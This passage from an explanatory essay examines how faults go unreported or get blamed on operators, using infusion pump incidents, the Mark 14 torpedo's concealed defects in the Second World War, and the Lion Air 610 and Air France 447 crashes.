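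*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 studies of device reporting, 18 of them from India. About 45% of healthcare staff had encountered harm or a dangerous incident involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. These are percentages of staff, so they do not show what proportion of incidents went unreported; a nurse who had seen twenty incidents and reported one would count as someone who reports. Part of the reason for the low reporting was that 42% did not know a national monitoring programme existed, although 94% agreed that reporting makes patients safer.

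For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether their systems contained patient harm events that its own reviewers had already identified. This avoided relying on staff to recall incidents. Of 266 events, the hospitals had missed 49%, had captured 94 (35%), and gave unclear answers about the rest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Staff had not thought of almost half of the missed events as harm. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, which again suggests that a bad outcome does not guarantee a record.

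These events include every kind of harm in hospital care, and many had nothing to do with a machine. The inspection's data also cannot be used for a capture-recapture estimate, because they include the events reviewers found and the overlap with those the hospitals caught, but no count of events that the hospitals caught and the reviewers missed. The 35% is not directly comparable with the 14% in an earlier HHS OIG report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, because the 14% covers only incident reports and the 35% includes other kinds of monitoring.

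Even a few reports can be valuable. Šimunović, Kranjčec and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of health care professionals’ incident reports on medical devices in Croatia*, found only 85 reports from health professionals in ten years, most of them so incomplete that the researchers rated them "unqualified". Yet about two thirds had an important effect on the manufacturer's safety monitoring, either adding to what it knew about a risk or triggering a corrective action. The count can't show how often devices fail in Croatia, but a single description of a fault can be enough for an engineer to look for it.

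### How a design fault becomes a user error

A report can also list the wrong cause for a fault. The person who files it has to choose a cause, and when a machine and a person were both involved, the person is often easier to name. US Navy officers did this when they blamed submarine crews for defective torpedoes.

Infusion pumps, the best-known medical example, deliver a drug or other fluid into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse or other user types in. Some pumps had a software fault called key bounce, which occasionally made them register one key press as two. American Medical News (2010) described a report to the FDA about a pump that delivered heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 200 millilitres an hour when the nurse meant to give 20.

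Afterwards, the display and the pump's settings would show 200, just as if the nurse had pressed zero twice, and she might well believe that she had. Stobbe (2010) reports in *FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps* that people had blamed many pump problems on human error, with doctors or nurses thinking they had mistyped, but that FDA officials had come to believe software and design caused many of them.

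When operators usually correct a machine's errors, an investigator is more likely to blame the operator who misses one. Suppose the zero key on a pump bounces 200 times, entering an extra zero each time, and nurses notice and correct it 190 times. An investigator who examines one of the other ten cases will learn that hundreds of nurses use the same pump every day without trouble. Because the corrections went unreported, the nurse who missed the extra zero looks careless by comparison.

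FDA's *White Paper* (2010) gives the evidence that changed the agency's view. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of harm and other incidents associated with infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency accepted that some of the incidents might be user error, but concluded that many came from deficient design and engineering, which could cause a problem directly or lead the user into one. For example, some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If the dose depends on weight, a nurse who enters pounds where the pump expects kilograms will give 2.2 times the intended dose.

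The FDA's analysts reached this conclusion from reports and recalls, so the agency already had much of the information, but they had to look across manufacturers and types of pump to see the pattern. Until then, by its own account, the FDA had mostly dealt with pump failures case by case, and the same problems kept returning. Stobbe adds that the reports linked 710 deaths to pump problems over the five years, a figure the head of the FDA's device centre thought was probably too low.

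In the model, misclassification lowers the count further. If staff file 60% of machine A's 13.7 records as user error, an engineer who searches for design faults will find about 5.5 of the 200 real ones. Relabelling the misfiled records would recover only about 8 more, because nobody recorded the other 186 faults.

The FDA has changed much of how it reviews infusion pumps since 2010. In its final guidance, issued in December 2014, it asks manufacturers for a safety assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the pump deals adequately with the hazards of its intended use. The agency notes there that manufacturers had filed some problems under "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these to design. In answer to a question from manufacturers, it also says that a pump with a fail-safe feature can still malfunction in a way that the manufacturer has to report. Beginning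 in November 2011, the agency inspected all 20 manufacturers then making and registering pumps, and it has since seen better inspection results, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*.

The FDA changed its opinion of user error more than its rules on it. Brennan (2016), in *Device Reporting Requirements for Manufacturers*, quotes FDA guidance that such errors often reflect problems with labels, the user interface or other parts of the design, and that manufacturers should report them like other incidents. But the same guidance lets a manufacturer keep an event in its own complaint files if it decides user error was the sole cause and nobody died or suffered serious injury. If a nurse catches an extra zero before anyone is hurt, the manufacturer may never hear of it. If it does and judges the event a typing mistake, it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

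The people who classify incidents do not always find it clear what counts as a user error. Under the definition in FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), an error can count as a use error even if the machine contributed to it, provided device failure was not the sole cause. Doctors interviewed for *Challenges to Reporting Medical Device-Associated Adverse Events* (2026) said the line between user error and malfunction was often unclear in teaching hospitals, where staff tended to see a report as a way of assigning responsibility. Schwappach and colleagues point out that when a confusing screen leads to a wrong dose, staff are likely to file it as a medication error, so anyone who later searches the records for software problems will miss it.

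AONL's *FDA alerts providers to infusion pump danger* (2020) reported 55 injuries and one death involving the Alaris pump system, which its manufacturer had recalled over software and other errors. IVTeam's *Baxter infusion pump recall reported by FDA* describes another recall two years later. If a nurse acknowledged a Baxter pump's alarm for a blocked line and restarted the pump before fully clearing the blockage, the pump might not sound the alarm again. Over five years, Baxter had received reports of 51 serious injuries and three deaths potentially associated with the problem. Someone investigating only one of those cases could reasonably have written that the nurse failed to clear the line.

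These recalls do not show whether pumps have become safer since 2010. A manufacturer may recall more pumps because the pumps are worse, because nurses report more problems, or because engineers now recognise a design fault where they used to see a typing error.

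## How the defects of the Mark 14 torpedo stayed hidden in wartime

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its newest submarines relied on the Mark 14, a steam-driven torpedo that nobody had yet fired at an enemy. Over the next 21 months, their crews ran into three serious defects. The torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than the crews set it. Its magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all. The firing pin, which should have set off the charge on contact, tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely.

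The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed the Mark 14, and it developed and tested torpedoes at a station in Newport, Rhode Island. As with the infusion pumps, suspicion fell first on the operators, in this case the submarine captains and their crews. Rowland and Boyd later conceded much of the captains' case in the Bureau's official history, *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, which describes "the diabolical way in which each defect concealed another".

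### What was wrong with the torpedo

A torpedo holds its depth by measuring water pressure, which rises with depth. If the pressure is too low for the chosen depth, the depth gear moves the rudders and the torpedo descends. On the Mark 14, the designers had moved this gear to the tapering tail. Frederick Milford, in a 1996 article for the Naval Submarine League, explains why that was a mistake. Compared with still water at the same depth, water flowing past a torpedo presses harder on the nose and less hard on the tail. The difference grows with the square of the speed. At 45 knots, the extra pressure on the nose equals that of 88 feet of seawater, so a shortfall at the tail only a tenth as large would send the torpedo almost 9 feet too deep.

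A difference in weight added to the error. For practice runs, crews replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid. The head emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated and they could recover it. The exercise head had once weighed about the same as the warhead, but the Bureau then increased the explosive charge in stages from 507 to 668 pounds, which made the real torpedoes heavier than the practice ones.

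The Mark 6 magnetic exploder was meant to go off underneath a ship, where the hull had no armour. A steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field. As a torpedo entered the distorted region, the changing field produced a voltage in a coil, and a circuit amplified the voltage and released the firing pin. Where the Earth's field slopes steeply, as at Newport, Rhode Island, the change is sharpest almost directly below the keel. Closer to the magnetic equator it is sharpest farther from the keel, so an exploder that worked at Newport could fire too soon in the tropics. Rowland and Boyd put the error at up to 50 feet. The Bureau also found faults in the exploder's small electric generator.

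The contact mechanism was older and simpler. A spring drove the firing pin into a percussion cap, but the pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. In a square hit, the torpedo stopped so abruptly that the pin jammed against its guides or bent them. The mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots, which nearly doubled the forces on the pin. Glancing hits were gentler and set off the charge more often, so perfect aim made an explosion less likely.

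### A recorder with the same error

Newport had tested the torpedo's depth many times before the war with the depth and roll recorder, an instrument in the exercise head that also measured depth by water pressure. The recorder happened to take in water at a point where the flow reduced the pressure almost as much as it did at the tail.

Let *e* be the error of the depth gear in feet and *f* the error of the recorder. Then

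true depth = set depth + *e*

recorded depth = true depth − *f* = set depth + *e* − *f*

If the two errors, *e* and *f*, are equal, the recorder always shows the set depth. Suppose both are 8 feet and the crew sets the torpedo to run at 10 feet. It runs at 18 feet, and the recorder shows 10. More runs would give the same false agreement, even at higher speeds, because both errors grow with speed in the same way. Calibrating the recorder in still water would not reveal the problem either, because both errors come from the flow and the recorder reads correctly without it.

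Exercises at sea could not reveal the fault because crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target, so that neither would be damaged, and nobody measured how far under they went. One plain warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired off Coronado, California, malfunctioned. Many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The Bureau sent an officer, who paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud.

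Newport occasionally checked the depth another way, by firing a torpedo through a net and measuring where the hole was. Because nets drift in a current and hang differently in water than in air, the staff trusted the recorder when the two disagreed. Nets were imprecise, but there was no reason for their errors to match those of a pressure gauge in direction and size, so a net was a better check on a pressure gauge than the recorder was.

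Early wartime tests at Newport found part of the Mark 14's depth error. According to Milford, trials in October 1941 suggested that the torpedo ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. Trials in February and March 1942 gave the same figure, and the Bureau informed the whole submarine force at the end of April. According to an article on HistoryNet, the Bureau reasoned that four feet would hardly matter against a large warship, and that the magnetic exploder would set off any torpedo that passed under a shallower ship. It concluded that the crews must be making mistakes, although the exploder was untested.

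In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, tested the torpedoes by having them fired through 500 feet of fishing net moored off Albany. They ran an average of 11 feet too deep. The Bureau of Ordnance objected that his crews had not balanced the torpedoes correctly. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) recounts that Lockwood repeated the test and got the same result. The Bureau investigated again only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. On 1 August it told the fleet that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep.

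The nets settled the question because the holes showed how deep each torpedo had run, regardless of the water pressure on its hull. But the Bureau accepted the result only after the test was repeated and the Navy's top leaders pressed it to. Submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat by the time Lockwood fired his first test shot. Matthews, drawing on a television documentary, calls Lockwood's test the first controlled one since 1926, but this overlooks Newport's own trials that winter.

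### How one defect hid the next

Three defects are harder to find when they are all in one weapon than when each is in a different weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews fire 100 well-aimed torpedoes at the sides of ships, and 80 run too deep and pass underneath without exploding. The magnetic exploder sets off 14 of the other 20, some of them too early. The remaining six hit the hull and depend on the contact pin, which fails half the time, so the crews hear three duds.

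If somebody corrects the depth gear, all 100 torpedoes run at the right depth. The magnetic exploder sets off 70, and the other 30 strike the hull, where 15 of them are duds. If the crews then switch off the magnetic feature, all 100 depend on the firing pin and 50 are duds. The number of duds has risen from 3 before the depth correction to 15 and then to 50, although nobody has changed the pin.

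In broad outline, once captains allowed for the depth error in August 1942, more torpedoes hit, and it became clear that many were exploding early. These explosions had been rare while the torpedoes ran far below their targets. Once the Navy switched off the magnetic feature in mid-1943, the early explosions stopped and duds became more common.

The defects could also cancel each other out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side might run too deep and pass underneath, where the magnetic exploder might set it off and do real damage. To the captain this looked like a normal success. More often the defects made each other worse. Early in 1942 the Bureau recommended setting torpedoes to pass 10 feet below the keel. Because they ran 10 feet too deep, they passed 20 feet below it, where even a working magnetic exploder might not respond.

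Premature explosions were especially misleading because they looked like hits through a periscope. The captain saw a column of water beside the target and claimed a success, but the target sailed on. If intelligence later showed that the ship was still afloat, his superiors had reason to doubt his other reports, including those about his torpedoes.

American Heritage's *Culpable Negligence*, a memoir by a former officer of the submarine *Trigger*, describes a night in October 1942 when one of *Trigger*'s torpedoes ran in a circle and exploded close by. The officer came to believe that the crew survived because the magnetic exploder fired too early, as it did against Japanese ships. His explanation is a guess about an explosion that nobody saw, but it fits what other submarines reported.

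The same memoir calls circular running a fourth defect, which the Navy did not correct during the war, although destroyers' torpedoes already had a device to prevent it. Nearly every submarine had at least one torpedo turn back towards it, and the usual response was to dive. Diving in time saved the crew but left the fault in place, and crews that were hit could rarely report it. Seven of the 42 submarines lost on patrol left survivors who could explain what had happened, and two of the seven, *Tang* and *Tullibee*, had been sunk by their own torpedoes. (*Tang*'s was a newer electric model.) Another 20 vanished for unknown reasons. If the same share of those were sunk this way, the number would be about six. The officer also calculates a lower figure of about two by including the 15 other losses, which had known causes other than circular runs.

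### What the captains changed and what they wrote down

Captains who saw torpedoes pass under their targets began to set them shallower. The *Trigger* officer recalls that the more successful captains used a setting of three feet against large ships and zero against small ones. *Trigger*'s crew tried to fire from 1,500 yards with a setting of six feet, because that combination seemed to work. After August 1942, captains could allow for the 10-foot error with the Bureau's approval, which turned their workaround into an interim fix.

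The other workaround was to switch off the magnetic feature and rely on the contact pin. Torpedoes were scarce, and captains had orders to use the magnetic exploder so that one torpedo would be enough for each target. In December 1941, Tyrell Jacobs, captain of the submarine *Sargo*, had the feature disabled anyway on the boat's first war patrol. Milford says Jacobs got into considerable difficulty for it. His superiors clearly knew about the workaround, and they rejected it.

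They were no more receptive to complaints. Matthews quotes a submarine officer's account of an inspection early in 1942 by the Bureau's torpedo expert, who interrupted the crew's preparations and turned a torpedo's gyroscope the wrong way round. The officer corrected the mistake, which could have sent the torpedo badly off course. The expert pointed out no faults in the crew's work, but his report blamed the crews for all the torpedo problems.

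Captains treated this way probably did not report everything they did. The best evidence is the *Trigger* memoir, which says that the shallow settings were "not officially reported in our patrol reports". Captains were disobeying specific orders, most of their torpedoes missed anyway, and they expected censure. Over drinks between patrols, they passed on what they had learned.

The officer had no obvious reason to invent this first-hand account, in which he admits to misconduct. But it is one man's testimony, written nearly forty years later, and its chronology is loose. He describes officials in Washington as still refusing in October 1942 to admit how deep the torpedoes ran, more than two months after the Bureau had announced the 10-foot error. The account also covers only depth settings.

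The evidence that captains secretly disabled the magnetic exploder is weaker. The claim that they did so and doctored their reports comes mainly from Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), which combined wartime records with interviews of hundreds of veterans. According to another article for the Naval Submarine League, oral tradition had by then filled gaps in the record, and post-war nostalgia affected some of what Blair heard. Rowland and Boyd confirm that switching off the magnetic feature had become popular before the Navy approved it, but they do not say that captains hid it.

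If captains commonly recorded false depth settings, their reports would have done more harm than not reporting at all. A captain who set a torpedo to run at three feet, hit his target and wrote down the prescribed 13 feet would have given the Bureau of Ordnance false evidence that its depth gear worked.

Sources disagree by a month on when the Pacific Fleet approved switching off the magnetic feature. The official history by Rowland and Boyd gives 24 July 1943, Milford gives 24 June, and Matthews says June. June is more likely because submarines began to report more duds once the feature was off, and the most famous series of duds, from the submarine *Tinosa*, occurred on 24 July. An order issued that day could hardly have exposed them. The official history may have confused two events that fell on the 24th of successive months.

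### Nine failures in 1,800 shots

Submariners were convinced that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early. The Bureau studied combat reports and concluded that the figure was no more than 2%. Rowland and Boyd consider the true number impossible to determine. The Bureau's figure would have been too low, though, because captains who mistook early explosions for hits recorded them as hits. The submariners' figure was an impression and could have been too high or too low.

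The contact pin's reported record was even better. In mid-1943, the Pacific submarine command reported over 600 hits and only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired from Pearl Harbor, a failure rate of 0.5%. According to the official history, no navy could match this record, including the US Navy, because the report was inaccurate. The history also points out that the fleet wrote the report and the Bureau only received it.

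The choice of denominator is probably part of the explanation. Many of the 1,800 torpedoes missed, and the magnetic exploder set off others before the pin was needed. A captain could also mistake a dud for a miss. In the earlier counting model, most of the pin's faults had little chance of being recorded.

On 24 July 1943, *Tinosa* found one of Japan's largest tankers. The submarine's first two groups of torpedoes exploded and left the tanker unable to move, so the captain, Dan Daspit, could take his time. He fired one torpedo after another from an ideal position and noted the details of each shot, but none exploded. He took his last remaining torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for inspection.

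Matthews's account gives 12 duds, but according to the official history, *Tinosa* fired only 15 torpedoes and claimed 12 hits, including those that exploded. Other accounts put the duds at nine. Even by that count, one submarine had as many contact failures in a few hours as the fleet had reported for 1,800 shots. If the pin failed in only 1.5% of hits (the fleet's nine failures in about 600 hits), the chance of nine failures in a row would be less than one in ten million billion.

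That calculation assumes the failures were independent, when a bad batch of torpedoes or a careless crew could have caused them all. But the torpedo Daspit brought back was in good condition. Within a month, another submarine, *Haddock*, damaged a tanker with two hits and then fired 11 more torpedoes at it without an explosion.

*Tinosa*'s record does not show the pin's overall failure rate either. Rowland and Boyd say that the attack exaggerated the problem, which is consistent with the physics. Because the target was motionless, Daspit could hit it squarely every time, which was the worst case for the pin. Against moving ships, more of the hits would have been glancing.

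Lockwood, who now commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. His staff also dropped warheads without explosive from 90 feet onto steel plates, so that they hit at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's speed. About 70% of the exploders failed when the warheads hit squarely. The Bureau meanwhile fired torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay and found the same fault. Workers at Pearl Harbor made the firing pin lighter, the Bureau added a stronger spring, and the pin worked.

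### What the Navy lost by switching the exploder off

Switching off the magnetic feature was sensible for a captain at sea because it prevented early explosions, which wasted torpedoes and warned the enemy. Matthews adds that the feature had been designed to sink armoured battleships, while submarines were mostly attacking merchant ships, which could be sunk without it. The Navy discovered how bad the contact pin was only by switching the magnetic feature off.

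But the Bureau also wanted to repair the magnetic exploder, so it needed to know how each new version performed in combat. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder's development and now commanded submarines in the South West Pacific, refused to follow the Pacific Fleet's order. Matthews presents this as a designer defending his own work. Rowland and Boyd instead report that Christie was not satisfied with the device but feared that nobody would develop it further during the war if his command gave it up too.

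His submarines were poorly suited to testing the magnetic exploder, because it had been designed for northern latitudes and they operated in the south. Torpedoes kept exploding early, and he eventually had to give in. Milford dates this to December 1943, while the official history dates it to the spring of 1944. The magnetic exploder received no service tests after April 1944.

The Bureau corrected a fault in the electrical design, sent improved exploders to the fleet and issued a new formula for depth settings, but captains left the magnetic feature off. By the end of the war it had two new magnetic or similar exploders that it considered ready for trial at sea. In 1944 neither the captains nor the Bureau could tell whether an improved version was any better, because with the feature off, the number of recorded early explosions had fallen to zero and would have done so whether or not the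 exploder had been fixed.

Leaving the feature on throughout the fleet would have done a lot of harm just to get this information. A few submarines in northern waters could have tested each new version, but their crews would have borne the risk for everyone else. Still, Milford is certain that the exploder sank some, and perhaps a large fraction, of the 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping that submarines destroyed up to August 1943.

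### Why it took 21 months

The delays differed across the three defects. The Bureau took almost eight months of war to acknowledge the full depth error. About eleven more months passed before the Pacific Fleet gave up on the magnetic exploder. A working repair for the contact pin then came about two months after *Tinosa*'s attack. The Bureau could see this last fault in isolation and had come to believe in it, and Milford calls its response notably prompt.

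The official history describes many complaints from the submarine commands about depth, early explosions and duds. On the whole, then, the operators did report the flaws, and hidden workarounds cannot account for most of the delay. The Bureau explained the reports away, and it had some grounds for doing so. Some captains hit with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with less than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters, which suggested that skill mattered a great deal. About 40% of attacks also took place from periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to judge a ship's course or see what a torpedo had done.

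Inadequate testing before the war was a more important cause. A torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy did not want to destroy one to learn whether it worked. The magnetic exploder sank an old submarine in a trial in May 1926, but nobody fired another live one at a ship during the rest of its pre-war development. In 1939, a physicist sent to Newport to study unexplained early explosions found four causes and reported that the engineers were not using proper tests. The Navy kept the exploder's existence secret from the fleet until 1941, so crews could not practice with it or criticize it before then. During the war, the head of the Bureau, Admiral William Blandy, wrote that nobody there or at Newport had apparently questioned the design. He ordered that no torpedo device become standard without tests that resembled battle.

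Concealment may still have made a small difference. If more captains had written down the shallow settings that worked, the Bureau would have had a rough measurement of the depth error months before anyone tested for it with a net, though it might have dismissed this too. The Bureau's refusal to listen and the captains' concealment also reinforced each other, since captains who expected blame had less reason to be candid, and their incomplete reports made it easier to blame them.

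*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study based on patrol reports and official letters, argues that the Bureau's denial was inevitable because of how experts acquire and defend their knowledge. That is hard to establish from one case. Milford points out that in the same years the Navy shared its radar research with the Army and two large companies, and the Bureau brought in outside firms for its secret gun-control equipment. Newport, by contrast, had held a monopoly on torpedoes since 1923 and worked in isolation. An outside engineer who understood fluid flow might have noticed that the pressure port was badly placed.

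German torpedoes had nearly the same defects: poor depth control, an inadequately tested magnetic exploder, and a contact exploder that failed at certain angles. Milford, citing the memoirs of Admiral Karl Dönitz, says that the German torpedo experts responded in many of the same ways as the Americans. Dönitz commanded the U-boats, so he was not a neutral witness to a quarrel between his captains and the experts. Still, the similarities make it unlikely that the cause was peculiar to Newport or to American budgets. The *Trigger* officer believed that the Germans had solved their problems in a few weeks of hard work, but gives no evidence for the timing.

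The German navy court-martialled four senior officers over its own torpedoes and found them guilty, while the US Navy, according to American Heritage, took no action against those responsible for the Mark 14.

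## How successful recoveries are taken as proof that a machine is safe

The Bureau of Ordnance trusted the Mark 14's contact pin partly because hardly anyone had reported it failing. Engineers and managers can be misled just as badly when they know about the failures, if operators have coped with every one. For example, if an airline learns that a sensor failed on a dozen flights and every crew landed safely, its managers may wrongly conclude that the aircraft can tolerate a failed sensor.

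But the twelve landings are evidence about the aircraft and its pilots together. In the earlier counting model, a flaw appears in a share *p* of uses and operators compensate in a share *c* of those cases, so the rate of bad outcomes is

*p* × (1 − *c*)

If the sensor fails once in 10,000 flights and crews cope 99% of the time, the airline can expect one accident in a million flights. If less experienced crews cope only 80% of the time, it can expect 20. A long run without accidents suggests that the accident rate is low, but it doesn't show whether that is because the machine rarely fails or because operators usually recover when it does. The next operator may lack the skill or information that saved the others, or may be less lucky.

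Operators can make the same mistake about an alarm. If restarting the machine after an alarm has always been harmless, they will probably restart it again when the alarm has a new cause.

### The flight before Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The evening before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, reconstructed both flights in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

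The trouble came from a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Engineers in Denpasar had just replaced the left sensor because of earlier faults in the captain's speed and altitude readings. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Boeing had given the 737 MAX MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when the angle of attack is too large. MCAS used only one sensor, so a single false reading could set it off repeatedly. The pilots' manuals did not describe it.

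On the evening flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and kept going. The captain compared the instruments, decided the ones on his side were wrong, and let the first officer fly. He then noticed that the trim, which sets the position of the stabiliser, was moving the nose down by itself. He switched off the electric trim. When he switched it on again the problem returned, so he left it off and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit gave them an extra person to watch the instruments. None of the checklists they used told them to land at the nearest suitable airport, and they flew on to Jakarta.

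In the aircraft's log, the captain wrote that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that gives the controls their feel. He left out that the stick shaker had activated, that he had used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, and that he had switched off the trim. In a separate electronic report to the airline, he mentioned that the trim had run the wrong way, but he blamed this on the faulty speed readings.

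That night, engineers in Jakarta worked on the problems recorded in the log. They flushed the parts that measure air pressure for the captain's speed and altitude displays and cleaned an electrical connector, and the systems passed ground tests. Nobody checked the angle-of-attack sensor. KNKT concluded that the defect entry was incomplete and the fault remained.

The morning crew could therefore read about an instrument fault and a repair, but not that something had kept pushing the nose down or that switching off the trim had stopped it. On flight 610, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times, and the captain kept raising it with the electric trim switches on his control column. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

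The gaps in the log are one of nine contributing factors in the KNKT report. Several others concern Boeing, which made MCAS depend on one sensor, gave pilots no guidance on the system, and made wrong assumptions about how they would respond to a malfunction. Boeing had also failed to enable an alert that should have shown when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, so the evening crew had no such message to report. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and KNKT could not establish that the engineers in Denpasar had tested it properly. The accident crew managed the emergency poorly, and their training records had already shown some of these weaknesses. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) adds that, according to an advance copy of the report, Lion Air should have grounded the jet after the earlier faults,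 and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs.

The safe landing, the short log entry and the ground tests together made the Lion Air aircraft appear to have a minor instrument problem, and the airline put passengers on it the next morning. Nobody at the airline is known to have argued that the landing proved the aircraft sound. A fuller log entry might not have saved the passengers, since the engineers could still have missed the sensor fault, but the next captain would at least have learned from it about a remedy that had worked a few hours earlier.

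After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots that they could switch off the electric trim. Less than five months later, as Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after take-off. Its pilots had switched off the electric trim, but they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand, and they appear to have switched the power back on. An earlier crew had recovered by switching off the trim, but their success did not show that the procedure would work at every speed.

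### The frozen probes before Air France 447

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the speeds on the pilots' displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

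A simulation in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, suggests that if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with only small changes in height and nose angle.

Many other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and landed safely, but nobody had a full count of them. Airbus knew of 16 incidents on its A330 and A340 aircraft between February 2005 and March 2009, reported by ten airlines. Air France had nine safety reports from its own A330 and A340 crews, all filed between May 2008 and March 2009. After the accident, Air France searched its recorded flight data and found six more incidents that no crew had raised in a safety report. The captains had written maintenance notes about these six, but the notes mentioned only some of the typical symptoms, or none. Before the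 crash, the airline had identified nine of at least 15 incidents.

When successful recoveries go unreported, a fault seems rarer than it is. Each occurrence also seems more dangerous than it is, because failed recoveries make up a larger share of the reports.

#### What Airbus concluded from the incidents

Airbus classed the sudden loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four levels (minor, major, critical and catastrophic). It reviewed each of the 16 incidents, found that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and kept the classification. The approved procedure did not require Airbus to notify the regulator of a failure in this class.

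The classification assumed that airlines trained their crews in a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots were supposed to disconnect the automatic controls and, if safety was at risk, set the nose angle and engine thrust to values known to keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. BEA had enough data to study 13 earlier incidents closely. Neither the recordings nor the crews' accounts showed that anyone had applied the procedure, and four crews had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed. The incidents that seemed to support the classification therefore contradicted one of its assumptions.

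These crews recovered for other reasons. The failures were fairly short, with the longest continuous loss of valid speed lasting three minutes and 20 seconds. Most pilots concentrated on flying the aircraft, and apart from deliberate descents, the aircraft's height varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. But an incident from November 2003, which BEA left out of the 13 because it had no crew report, was much rougher. When the autopilot on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go. Over four minutes they alternated between strong upward and downward movements, and the forces in the cabin ranged from almost twice normal gravity to slightly less than zero. The aircraft's height changed by less than 600 feet, so someone who looked only at the outcome or the altitude would have missed how similar the crew's reactions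 were to those on Air France 447.

The number of safe outcomes was not very reassuring either. If half of such incidents ended in a crash, the chance of 16 recoveries in a row would be 1 in 65,536, so a risk that high is almost impossible. But smaller risks that would still be unacceptable remain possible. If nine crews in ten always coped, one in ten never did, and each incident happened to a random crew, the chance of 16 safe outcomes would be 0.9^16, or about 19%. The missing reports would lengthen the run, but even 22 recoveries would have about a 10% chance.

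#### How the recoveries affected the replacement of the probes

In September 2007, Airbus recommended a newer probe, made by Thales, saying it performed better in heavy rain and severe icing. Air France had not had this kind of trouble on its long-haul fleet, so it decided to fit the new model only when an old probe failed. In May 2008, an Air France plane lost its speed readings at high altitude, the airline's first such incident. By autumn, Air France was asking Airbus what caused these incidents and how to prevent them. Airbus answered that ice crystals were probably the cause, but that the new probe was unlikely to help. In November, Airbus removed the claim about icing from its recommendation.

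Air France's safety staff interviewed most of the pilots who had reported the problem and heard nothing that suggested an immediate risk. That autumn, the airline decided that the incidents did not immediately affect safety. Such interviews, like the submarine reports about circling torpedoes, are limited because only survivors can give them. Even so, two of the nine captains had warned in their written reports that the failure could destabilise a crew, because the pilots had to work out what was happening.

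Air Caraïbes reacted more strongly to less evidence, deciding after two incidents to replace the probes on all its A330s. Its director wrote to the French aviation authority, which asked the European regulator, EASA, whether it would require the change. In December 2008, Airbus told EASA that it knew of 17 cases since 2003 and could not explain why nine of them had occurred in 2008, but that the fleet remained airworthy. On 30 March 2009, EASA confirmed the "major" classification and declined to require new probes.

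In April, Airbus told Air France that the new probe had done better in icing after all in tests by Thales. Within days, the airline decided to replace the probes on its entire A330 and A340 fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash, but the aircraft that flew from Rio still had the old probes.

The safe landings explain only part of this delay. Airbus had a technical reason to doubt that the new probe would help, and no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft meets at high altitude. Because of that limit, nobody can be sure that the new probes would have kept working that night. BEA's main criticism of how these incidents were handled is that Airbus, the airlines and the regulators did not notice that crews were not using the existing procedure. They exchanged a great deal of information about the hardware, but considered the risk under control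 because the procedure existed and no known flight had strayed far from its path.

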